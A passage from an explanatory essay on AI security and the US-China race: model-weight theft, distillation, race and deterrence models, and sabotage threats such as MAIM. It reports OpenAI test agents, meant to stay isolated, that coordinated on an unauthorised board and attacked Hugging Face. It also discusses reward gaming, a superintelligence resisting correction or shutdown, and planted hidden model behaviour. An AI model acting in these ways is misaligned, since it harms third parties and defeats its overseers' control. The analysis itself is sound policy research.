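Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, noticed that shortly before Anthropic announced the 2025 standard, it stopped promising protection against employees who already had access to the systems that handle the weights. This exception is serious because Aleynikov and Ding were both employees who took material their jobs let them open.

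RAND's classes may also be out of date, because they depend on skilled attackers being scarce and expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened test network at a median cost of $168. A small gang using a similar model without safeguards might do work that took ten professionals in 2024. Developers can use the same models to find their own weak points, and they usually get new models first. But they have to find nearly all the weak points, because a thief may need only one.

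### The Justice Department's task force

On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche had created in a memo of 13 October. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, including today's models. The memo, as quoted by National Law Review, lists three sources of misuse: foreign states and the groups they sponsor, international criminal organisations, and people or companies "engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct".

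The Justice Department's task force on AI misuse will coordinate criminal and civil cases, recommend which to pursue first, and advise on new laws. It includes the FBI and the department's national security, antitrust and fraud divisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before bringing charges in a case involving AI. It works with the Super Intelligence Force, a separate federal body led by the director of national intelligence.

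The memo's list is broad enough to cover a Chinese laboratory that uses fake accounts, a ransomware gang and an American start-up that lies to its investors. But the task force has to work with existing law. The Ding case showed how hard it can be to prove a link to a foreign government, even when the defendant lived in California and had applied to a Chinese state programme.

Distillers are harder to prosecute. Distillation is not illegal in itself, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Prosecutors could treat the fake accounts as fraud, but most of the suspects are presumably in China, which does not extradite its own citizens. When US officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised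 nothing specific.

Sanctions are therefore a likelier penalty than prison, and Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened them in July. Uren (2026), in the May security newsletter *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's earlier plans would frighten Chinese laboratories. Moonshot's reported move to Google's and Meta's models suggests that this scepticism was justified. Moonshot changed its behaviour because it lost access to Claude and ChatGPT, and even then it reportedly went on distilling.

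### Does easy theft make racing pointless?

If a country spends $100 billion to get a year ahead of its rival, but the rival can copy the result in a month, the country's lead lasts only a month. It might reasonably decide that this isn't worth hurrying for, and spend more time on safety instead.

The history of the atomic bomb is evidence against this argument. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave the Soviet Union detailed plans, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of an American one. The historian David Holloway estimated that spying saved the Soviet project a year or two. It could not save more because the project was also short of uranium, much as a Chinese company with Google's documents would be short of chips. The United States lost its monopoly sooner than most of its officials had expected, and in January 1950 President Truman responded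 by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb.

AI developers have behaved the same way so far. The US agencies say DeepSeek's campaigns began in late 2024, and American companies have kept releasing better models since. A company can earn a great deal from a model in the months before the copies catch up, and the prospect of copies gives it a reason to start on the next one. Copying also makes it cheaper for followers to keep competing.

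The argument is stronger for a government that races only because it wants a decisive strategic advantage. If its rival can always copy the latest model, a lead in models alone can't give it that advantage. A lead in chips still might, because a country that can run a million copies of a model has an advantage over one that can run only 50,000 copies of the same model.

### Does tight security frighten rivals?

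Better security would make a lead last longer, but a rival that can't see how large the lead is may assume the worst. Something like this happened in the late 1950s, when Soviet secrecy helped convince many American politicians that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful, but the United States was already committed to a large missile programme and carried on with it.

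However, a developer can secure a model's weights without hiding what the model can do. For example, any foreign government could read AISI's test results for Mythos Preview, although Anthropic kept the model from the public. The models most likely to alarm a rival are those a company uses internally and doesn't describe. Letting outsiders test those models and publish their findings would reduce rivals' fear without making the weights easier to steal.

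Disclosing test results about what a model can do also has drawbacks. A hostile government may not believe the results, and a thief would learn which model is worth stealing. A rival that believes the results and can't copy the model might consider sabotage instead. Still, the fear attributed to security comes mostly from secrecy about what models can do, and developers can choose how much of that to disclose.

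### What free weights leave to steal

When anyone can download a good open model, stealing a closed one gains the thief only its lead over the open one, which is currently a few months of progress. That lead is worth little to a company that wants cheap help with its accounts, but it could be worth a lot to an army that wants to break into networks before anyone repairs the flaws.

Published weights do less to reduce the motive to steal know-how, since developers who publish weights usually keep their training data and much of their method private. Publishing weights also spreads any abilities the developer copied from another model. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, complained in an April memo that there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" built on malicious copying, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*.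 If he is right about where these models got their skills, a criminal gang that could never have run 24,000 fake accounts can download the result for free. Anthropic warns that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

Stopping distillation would therefore keep some dangerous skills out of free models for longer. But it would also widen the gap between open and closed models, which would make stolen weights more valuable. A Chinese developer that can no longer distil Claude, and can't rent enough chips to train an equally capable model, has more reason to want Claude's weights than it had in February.

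## The race between the United States and China

A company that gets ahead in AI gains months of better sales. Some strategists think a country could gain far more, because the first to build a vastly more capable system might be able to dominate all others permanently. The system they have in mind is usually either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people at nearly all of them.

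### How a lead could become decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), describing it as enough for "complete world domination". In his account, whether the leading project gains this advantage depends on how far ahead it is and how quickly AI improves after reaching roughly human level.

Leads in past technology races were short. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. If leads in AI are similar, their importance depends largely on how fast AI improves. If AI becomes twice as capable every year, a leader six months ahead has a system about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it becomes twice as capable every week, six months is 26 doublings, and the leader's system is about 67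 million times as capable. Nobody can measure capability on such a scale, but the example shows why slow improvement would probably leave several powers in competition, while fast improvement might leave only one.

People who expect AI to improve fast usually argue that it could do AI research. Each model would help build a better one, which would do the same work faster, and the result might be an "intelligence explosion". Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible, given how much AI companies now rely on AI agents for programming. But people would still have to build chip factories, run experiments and manufacture weapons, and those steps may not speed up nearly as much.

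Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that superintelligence would have to defeat nuclear weapons, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities is hard to dominate. People who think this is possible suggest that AI might find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile.

### Nuclear weapons and the spread of AI

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could do either. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that the task is too complex and that an attacker could never rehearse it against the real target. The defender can also use decoys, move its launchers at random, keep its computers off outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

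An attacker would need near-perfect success to prevent nuclear retaliation. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average three survive, and the chance that none survives is about 5%. But this assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others. One successful attack on the system that transmits launch orders might disable all 300, so isolating that system's computers probably matters more than using decoys. Soviet engineers built Perimeter so that the country could retaliate even if an attack cut off its leaders' launch orders.

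Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That is true, but it is a reason to be unsure about superintelligence, not evidence that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear force. Fearon has the stronger case if AI becomes only somewhat better than today's. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same volume, points out that leaders act on their beliefs about AI even when those beliefs are wrong.

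A lead can also disappear because the technology spreads. Theft, distillation and published weights help followers catch up. Much of the strength a country gains from a technology also comes from using it widely, as happened with electricity. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, argue that a country can stay competitive without the best model if AI spreads gradually through economies. This argument fails if improvement is sudden, because adopting last month's version would help little if the leader's system had become a thousand times more capable since then.

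A decisive strategic advantage would therefore need several uncertain things to happen together. Governments could still race for one if enough officials believed it was possible.

### Are the two countries racing?

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The nearest thing so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered a year later. He compared it to the Manhattan Project in the order, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research. But Trump has talked as if there were a race. His administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and he proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

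Chip export controls are stronger evidence than speeches of whether the United States is racing, but it has applied them unevenly. In 2023 it extended the original limits to chips that Nvidia, the leading maker, had designed to fall just below them. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, an even weaker chip. A few months later it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much stronger H200 there, with the government taking 25%, though he kept the ban on its newest chips. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. The limits on renting chips abroad that took effect in November 2026 are evidence that it is racing, since they make it harder for Chinese companies to use the best American chips in other countries.

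There is less evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and say that China's public statements and actions do not clearly suggest it wants to get there first. Chinese developers also give away the weights of some of their best models, which would make little sense if the aim were domination. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) suggests that China may care more about getting AI into wide use than about building the most advanced models.

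But not all Chinese companies fit this picture. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and investments of over $53 billion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics of a moratorium use him as an example. A shortage of chips could also make a country that wants to race look like one that doesn't.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in lighter rules. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called in August 2026 for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A company that would profit from a claim about China's intentions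 may still be right, but the claim deserves more checking.

A race could also begin without either government wanting one. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A model that finds software flaws, for example, could be used for either. US officials may see chip controls as a way to keep a dangerous tool from a rival's army, while Chinese officials may see them as an attempt to keep China weak. China may then put more money into its own chips, which alarms US officials.

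Experts disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues in her volume with colleagues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when each side has to guess what the other has. A quicker and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that the danger comes from speed, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety.

### A model of cutting corners

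*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, turns a worry like Brundage's into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the model has five variables:

- **Capability** is how good a team is at building AI.
- **Safety effort** runs from 0 to 1 and is also the chance that the team's AI is safe if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety effort.
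- **The number of teams** can be two or more.
- **Enmity** also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 minus the enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
- **Information** is what the teams know: nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, know each other's capabilities, and have an enmity of 1. If the stronger team chooses a safety effort of 0.3, its score is 0.4. The weaker team can then choose 0.09, score 0.41 and win. This gives it only a 9% chance of a good result, but it prefers that to losing, which is worth nothing to it. To be sure of winning, the stronger team must therefore lower its safety effort to 0.2, the gap between their capabilities. It then wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster.

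If the enmity falls to 0.4, the stronger team can choose a safety effort of 0.5, for a score of 0.2. The weaker team could beat that score only with a safety effort below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3 to it. Losing is worth 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, so it has no reason to cut its safety effort that far. The chance of disaster falls to 50%. With full information, the winner's safety effort is the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

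Adding teams usually narrows the gap between the best two, which makes disaster more likely. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Information about capabilities also raises the risk. If two teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, each chooses a safety effort of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50%. This gives some reason to doubt Kreps's hope that an open race would be safer, although she is concerned with wars that start by miscalculation, and the model covers only accidents.

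The percentages mean little, because nobody knows how much capability developers give up for a given amount of safety work. A more serious limitation is that a disaster can never be worse than losing to one's worst enemy, since both are worth 0 in the model. Some people thought this way in the Cold War, when the slogan was "better dead than Red". The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when considering the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind.

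### When caution can last

The model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND sets no limit on how bad a disaster can be. Two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI carefully or accelerate. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If only one country accelerates, the careful one comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

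The table shows one country's average result when A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3.

| This country | Its rival | Result if the shared cost is 10 | Result if the shared cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Careful | 66 | 46 |
| Careful | Accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50, though both could have had 60 by being careful. When the cost is 30, they face a coordination game. Accelerating against a careful rival brings 46 instead of 60, so caution on both sides can last. A race can also last, because a country whose rival accelerates still does better by accelerating too.

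The threshold is (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is 16 here. Below it the countries are trapped in a race, and above it they can cooperate if each trusts the other to be careful. The model assumes that both governments agree about the benefits and dangers. It also assumes that one country's haste exposes both to the whole danger, so a country would not stay careful while its rival accelerated, even if the danger were 1,000.

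Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. The threat works best while AGI seems far off, because the countries then have more future cooperation to lose, provided that careful development benefits them more than accelerating until AGI arrives.

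### Why a worse disaster may not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) starts later, with the race under way and AGI nearly ready. Each side compares deploying AGI first with letting its rival do so. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first, and is worth nothing to the other side. Deploying it reduces the deployer's payoff by 10, and a disaster reduces each side's payoff by 500.

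Going first is worth 80% of 100, minus 20% of 500, minus 10, or −30. Letting the rival go first is worth −100, because the disaster would hit both sides. So each side wants to deploy, although it expects to end up worse off than if neither did. If the loss from a disaster is 5,000 instead, the results are −930 and −1,000. Going first is still better by 70, because the expected loss from disaster is the same whoever deploys.

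In this example, a country prefers to go first if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but can expect to gain overall only if the prize is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". If the disaster were ten times worse, the upper threshold would rise to about 1,260 and the lower one would stay the same. Nuclear deterrence is different because a country that decides not to strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a nuclear war would be, the less attractive it is to start one.

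The problem is worse if each side believes it is the more careful one. A country that gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe, and its rival's only 70%, adds another 50 to its expected payoff from going first. This extra incentive grows with the size of the disaster. Tan notes that the heads of several AI companies have given this reason for joining the race.

Everything here depends on the rival being about to deploy. If neither side deploys, each gets 0, which is much better than −30.

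### A pause out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be safe. In the paper, each of two countries chooses either to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause and put safety first. The 15% is an informed guess based on surveys of AI researchers, many of whom gave at least a 10% chance to a very bad outcome.

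A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, losing to a safe rival is worth 0. For two equally capable countries, and fairly low technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas give these results:

- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6, each country races whatever the other does.
- If it costs between 1.6 and 8.9, each country pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races.
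- If it costs more than 8.9, each country pauses even if the other races.

So a selfish government should pause alone if it thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as a safe win would be good. A smaller prize makes a joint pause easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, a joint pause becomes possible when a catastrophe is 0.8 times as bad as a safe win is good, instead of 1.6 times. If the countries are unequal, the leader might also pause while the follower keeps racing to catch up.

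Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite open letters from experts, opinion polls, the new government safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, so official concern can also fall.

### What one country gains by holding back alone

The models differ mainly on what a country achieves by holding back. In Tan's model it achieves nothing, because the rival deploys anyway and the danger is just as great. The RAND model has the same result when the rival races, but it also allows the rival to hold back, which removes the extra danger.

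Roussel and colleagues make the more favourable assumption that a country that pauses can still win. In the example above, it has an 18% chance of beating an equal rival that races, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. Pausing alone therefore reduces the overall risk from 15% to about 12%. When a catastrophe is bad enough, this small reduction outweighs a better chance of winning. If a country that paused could never win, its rival would certainly win and the risk would stay at 15%. A selfish country would then have no reason to pause alone, however bad the catastrophe, which is Tan's result.

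The paper's "pause" is closer to slow and careful development, since a country that stopped work entirely would not have an 18% chance of finishing first. The paper therefore makes a better case for going slowly than for a moratorium.

Tan's model does not describe the present well, because neither country has AGI ready to deploy and there is little evidence that China is racing to build it. The RAND coordination game seems to fit better, provided both governments think the danger is serious. In that game, a government's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, so American talk of an unavoidable race could help start one. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to talk about AI, which gives them some way to correct each other's expectations.

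### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman address people who want to race because they expect winning to bring a decisive advantage. They accept that assumption and examine what else it implies.

If superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. If the system improved suddenly enough to make the lead decisive, its builders would have very little time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

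A country building superintelligence might avoid an attack because its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, but then those rivals aren't racing and it has no reason to hurry. Secrecy probably wouldn't protect the project, because it would use enough electricity and equipment for foreign spies to notice. Rivals might also hold off because they expect to win themselves, but in that case the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

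For these reasons Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. Each country prefers that both hold back, and races only if it expects the other to race. They think a way to check compliance could give each side enough confidence to hold back. Their argument does not apply to everyone who wants to stay ahead of China. They say that in 2024 most US policy aimed at a general lead in technology rather than at superintelligence.

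The obvious reply is that China may race even if the United States holds back. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which this is a strong reason to race. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which the US government considers just as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. It therefore goes ahead.

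But the same government would hold back if inspections brought the chance of China going ahead down to 5%. The example also leaves out war. If building carried a 15% chance that China would attack to stop the American project, and an attack counted as equally bad, the total risk of building would rise to about 24%, which is worse than waiting. A government would have to make this choice using numbers that nobody can estimate well.

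Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more attractive argument for racing in 2024. A country with a comfortable lead, he argued, could use part of it to make its AI safe and still finish first. The Armstrong model partly supports this, because a leader with a capability gap of 0.6 can put three times as much effort into safety as one with a gap of 0.2 without losing its lead. But the rival will be trying to close the gap, and the leader has to slow down at the right moment without knowing exactly how far behind the rival is. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. It might not use a lead to improve safety even if it had one.

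### Would the winner control its own AI?

Racing makes sense only if the winner can use what it builds. Developers train models partly by rewarding results, and a model can learn to earn the reward in ways nobody intended. This is a nuisance in a weak model, but a superintelligence with the wrong aims might resist every attempt to correct it or switch it off. Rendall and colleagues warn that it could then take the dominant position both countries had been racing for.

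A much smaller loss of control happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the cyberattack skills of about 1,200 AI agents that it had meant to keep isolated. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had authorised. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

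OpenAI had trained these agents, held their weights, and decided what they could access. It still failed to keep them isolated, and it found out what they had done about a week after the attack ended. This is good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its agents for several days, and that agents can cooperate in ways their developer did not plan.

The incident is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would take over a country. The agents were being tested on hacking, so attacking computers was part of the task, and the same models might behave differently in ordinary work. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, a far narrower aim than gaining power. OpenAI moved to contain them once it understood what had happened. One incident at one company is also weak evidence about how often such things happen, or whether Chinese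 developers control their agents better.

Still, the incident is relevant to the models of racing. In the RAND example, if doubts about control reduce the benefit of coming first from 100 to 60, the dividing line falls from 16 to 8, so a smaller shared danger is enough to make caution stable. Tan predicts that a limited accident would do little to slow a race, because he treats it as evidence of how bad a disaster could be, which cancels out in his model. But the Hugging Face attack was mainly evidence about how likely a developer is to keep control, and that does affect a country's decision in the model. In his example, if the chance of a safe AGI falls from 80% to 40%, the prize has to be worth 25 instead of 12.5 before a country wants to go first, so a country that values it at 100 would still do so.

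If a government thinks its rival would lose control of a superintelligence, it has less reason to fear that the rival will use one to rule the world, but more reason to want the rival's program stopped. Building its own superintelligence first would not stop that program.

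## The proposal to deter rivals by threatening sabotage

A government that wants to stop a rival's AI project can damage it, or threaten to damage it if the work goes too far. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a national strategy around that threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI developers. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without causing its own destruction.

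### How the threat would work

Suppose the United States is close to building a superintelligence. It might be able to use the system to dominate China, or it might lose control of the system, which could endanger everyone, including China. China therefore has a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and the United States has the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one. If both governments know this, neither has much to gain from a sudden bid for dominance.

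The possible measures form an escalation ladder. A state might begin by spying on the project and secretly interfering with a model's training. It could go on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The other side has a chance to back down at each step.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI powers are already in this situation, without any treaty, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that data centres are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. It adds that security at most AI companies is lax and that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to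 spy on them.

On this view, governments mainly have to keep the situation stable by telling each other which activities they would treat as a threat, building data centres far from cities, allowing inspections, and not fortifying their projects so heavily that a rival panics.

MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation, and either could be right without the other. States might sabotage each other's projects even if it is a terrible idea, or refrain even if sabotage would make everyone safer.

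### The comparison with nuclear weapons

MAIM most resembles MAD in its reliance on rivals staying vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against missiles, because each felt safe only while it could still hit the other. Under MAIM, rivals would likewise have to leave their AI projects open to sabotage.

Most of the other similarities are weaker. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable, and they doubt that MAIM has any of them. Both work on AI policy, Delaney as a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The table sets their objections beside the answers from Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja.

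| What makes nuclear deterrence work | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable red line | Progress is gradual, with no single event to react to | Fully automated AI research is a red line, and vague lines can deter too |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Developers might hide a project or spread it out | Today's data centres are large and hot, and companies are easy to spy on |
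| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the attacker | The threat works without this |
| Forces for retaliation survive | Nobody knows whether they would | MAIM does not rely on retaliation |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail or only cause delay | Delay and extra cost are useful in themselves |
| The weapons don't act by themselves | An advanced AI might escape control | This gives even allies a reason to worry about a project |
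| Both sides understand all this | Few governments think in these terms yet | MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply is that MAIM is meant to stop a project before it becomes dangerous, whereas MAD is meant to punish an attack. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. Their reply answers the objections about retaliation and identifying the attacker. But it makes the other objections more serious, since a state that plans to strike first has to know when to strike and be able to do enough damage.

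A state threatened with sabotage also has less to lose than one threatened with nuclear retaliation, because it would lose mainly its superintelligence project rather than its cities. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that the state would also lose the project by stopping voluntarily, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. They are probably right, but slowing the race would achieve much less than preventing it.

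### Would the rival expect to lose everything?

MAIM assumes that a government would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival. The threat depends on how far ahead the rival is, not on how capable its system is. Wildeford and Delaney note that American and Chinese models were only about six months apart when they wrote, and that China could probably steal technology it could not build itself. Nuclear forces might also survive anything AI could do to them.

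Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of a few months could suddenly become enormous if AI took over AI research. They say that most leading AI companies plan for this, and that no government can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, is more doubtful. A state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail in some fields. Stokes also finds that AGI is the overriding goal in Silicon Valley but not yet among Chinese AI researchers. Officials who don't expect superintelligence are unlikely to risk a war over it.

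In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads in AI and China considers sabotage, though he thinks Russia might have a stronger motive because it has little hope of competing.

### Could it see the danger in time?

Hendrycks proposes drawing the red line at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. He thinks such a fleet would need months to produce a superintelligence, which would give a rival time to find out and respond.

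David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt frontier AI development, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is the latest possible moment to react, which leaves the rival no second chance if research speeds up faster than expected. A developer can also approach the line gradually. Suppose AI does 40% of a company's research this year, 60% next year and 80% the year after. No single step would look like a reason for war, and at 95% the company could still truthfully say that people are involved.

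The rival would also have to judge all this from outside. Satellites can spot a new data centre, but its chips can be used to answer customers' questions one week and to do AI research the next. Even developers have trouble predicting how good their next model will be, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when its threat applies.

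Hendrycks and Khoja answer part of this well. Nobody has announced exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no country has taken down the grid. Delaney gives a similar example, a Russian jet flying into NATO airspace. Pilots don't know exactly what would get them shot down, which gives them a reason to be cautious.

Vague red lines work when both sides can see what happened, such as a grid failing or a jet crossing a border, and can argue about it afterwards. With an AI project, they may not agree on what is happening. A government could miss a dangerous project, or it could strike a harmless one, which might start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

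### Could it cause enough delay?

Developers save copies of a model during training. If an attacker spoils a training run, the developers can go back to an earlier copy and lose only days or weeks of work. Destroyed chips take longer to replace, but frontier developers use many sites, and an attack on one would put the others on alert. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of Rehman's co-authors at RAND, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

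Abecassis has taken part in exercises in which players act as governments in an AI race. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, but in the games he had seen, the sabotage only slowed them down. He concedes that the sample is small.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead but loses one month of progress in every three to sabotage. A follower working at full speed catches up in 18 months. But if the leader does the same damage in return, both advance at two-thirds of their normal speed and the follower never catches up. Mutual sabotage gives everyone more time to work on safety, but it doesn't remove the lead that made the follower afraid.

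*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that in a game the United States and China play only once, each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding shared dangers such as loss of control makes cooperation possible. The exercises and the theory both suggest that states could come to sabotage each other habitually, which is different from deterring each other with the threat of sabotage.

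Delaney suggests that China could cause delay more subtly by planting hidden behaviour in an American model, or merely claiming to have done so, which might make the US military afraid to use it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this believable, since officials feared hidden changes even by an American supplier that had no evident wish to harm them.

### Would anyone believe the threat, and could both sides stop?

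A state that threatens an attack has to convince its rival that it would accept the consequences. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders take that seriously, they may prefer the risk of future American domination to the risk of immediate nuclear war. American leaders, who have heard many "final warnings" from China, may expect them to make that choice.

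Gradual escalation could solve part of the problem. China might begin with a small, deniable disruption and follow it with a larger one if nothing changed. Each step would show that China was serious, at less risk than a missile strike. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect governments to come to see such attacks as self-defence, because a bid for total dominance is itself aggressive. That argument may persuade a frightened government, but it has little support in international law. The law allows self-defence against an armed attack, and a research project isn't one.

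Keeping the attacks limited would be difficult too. The same data centre may train a model, process a bank's payments and store an army's maintenance records. A saboteur who only wants to delay the model may damage all three, and the victim will respond to the damage it can see. Building AI data centres away from cities and military sites, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would save lives and make an attacker's intent clearer. But a developer that pays for such a site also makes itself easier to attack, so it has little reason to build one unless its government insists.

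Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose its power, about a 60% chance that it would then delay the American project by at least six months, and about a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, the chance that events go as MAIM predicts is roughly 25%. These are one person's guesses, and moving all three down or up by ten points would change the result to 15% or 39%. Even 25% is high for a sequence of events that includes attacks on the territory of a nuclear power.

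No state is publicly known to have sabotaged another's frontier project, which is odd if MAIM already describes the world. Abecassis asks why the public record shows little beyond export controls. States may have sabotaged projects in secret, or no project may have seemed dangerous enough yet. Until one does, the claim that MAIM is already the default is mostly about what states could do.

### Why a strong state's promises are hard to believe

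When a country on the verge of dominance promises to leave its rivals alone, the promise often fails. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI could defeat a nuclear force, explained it in 1995.

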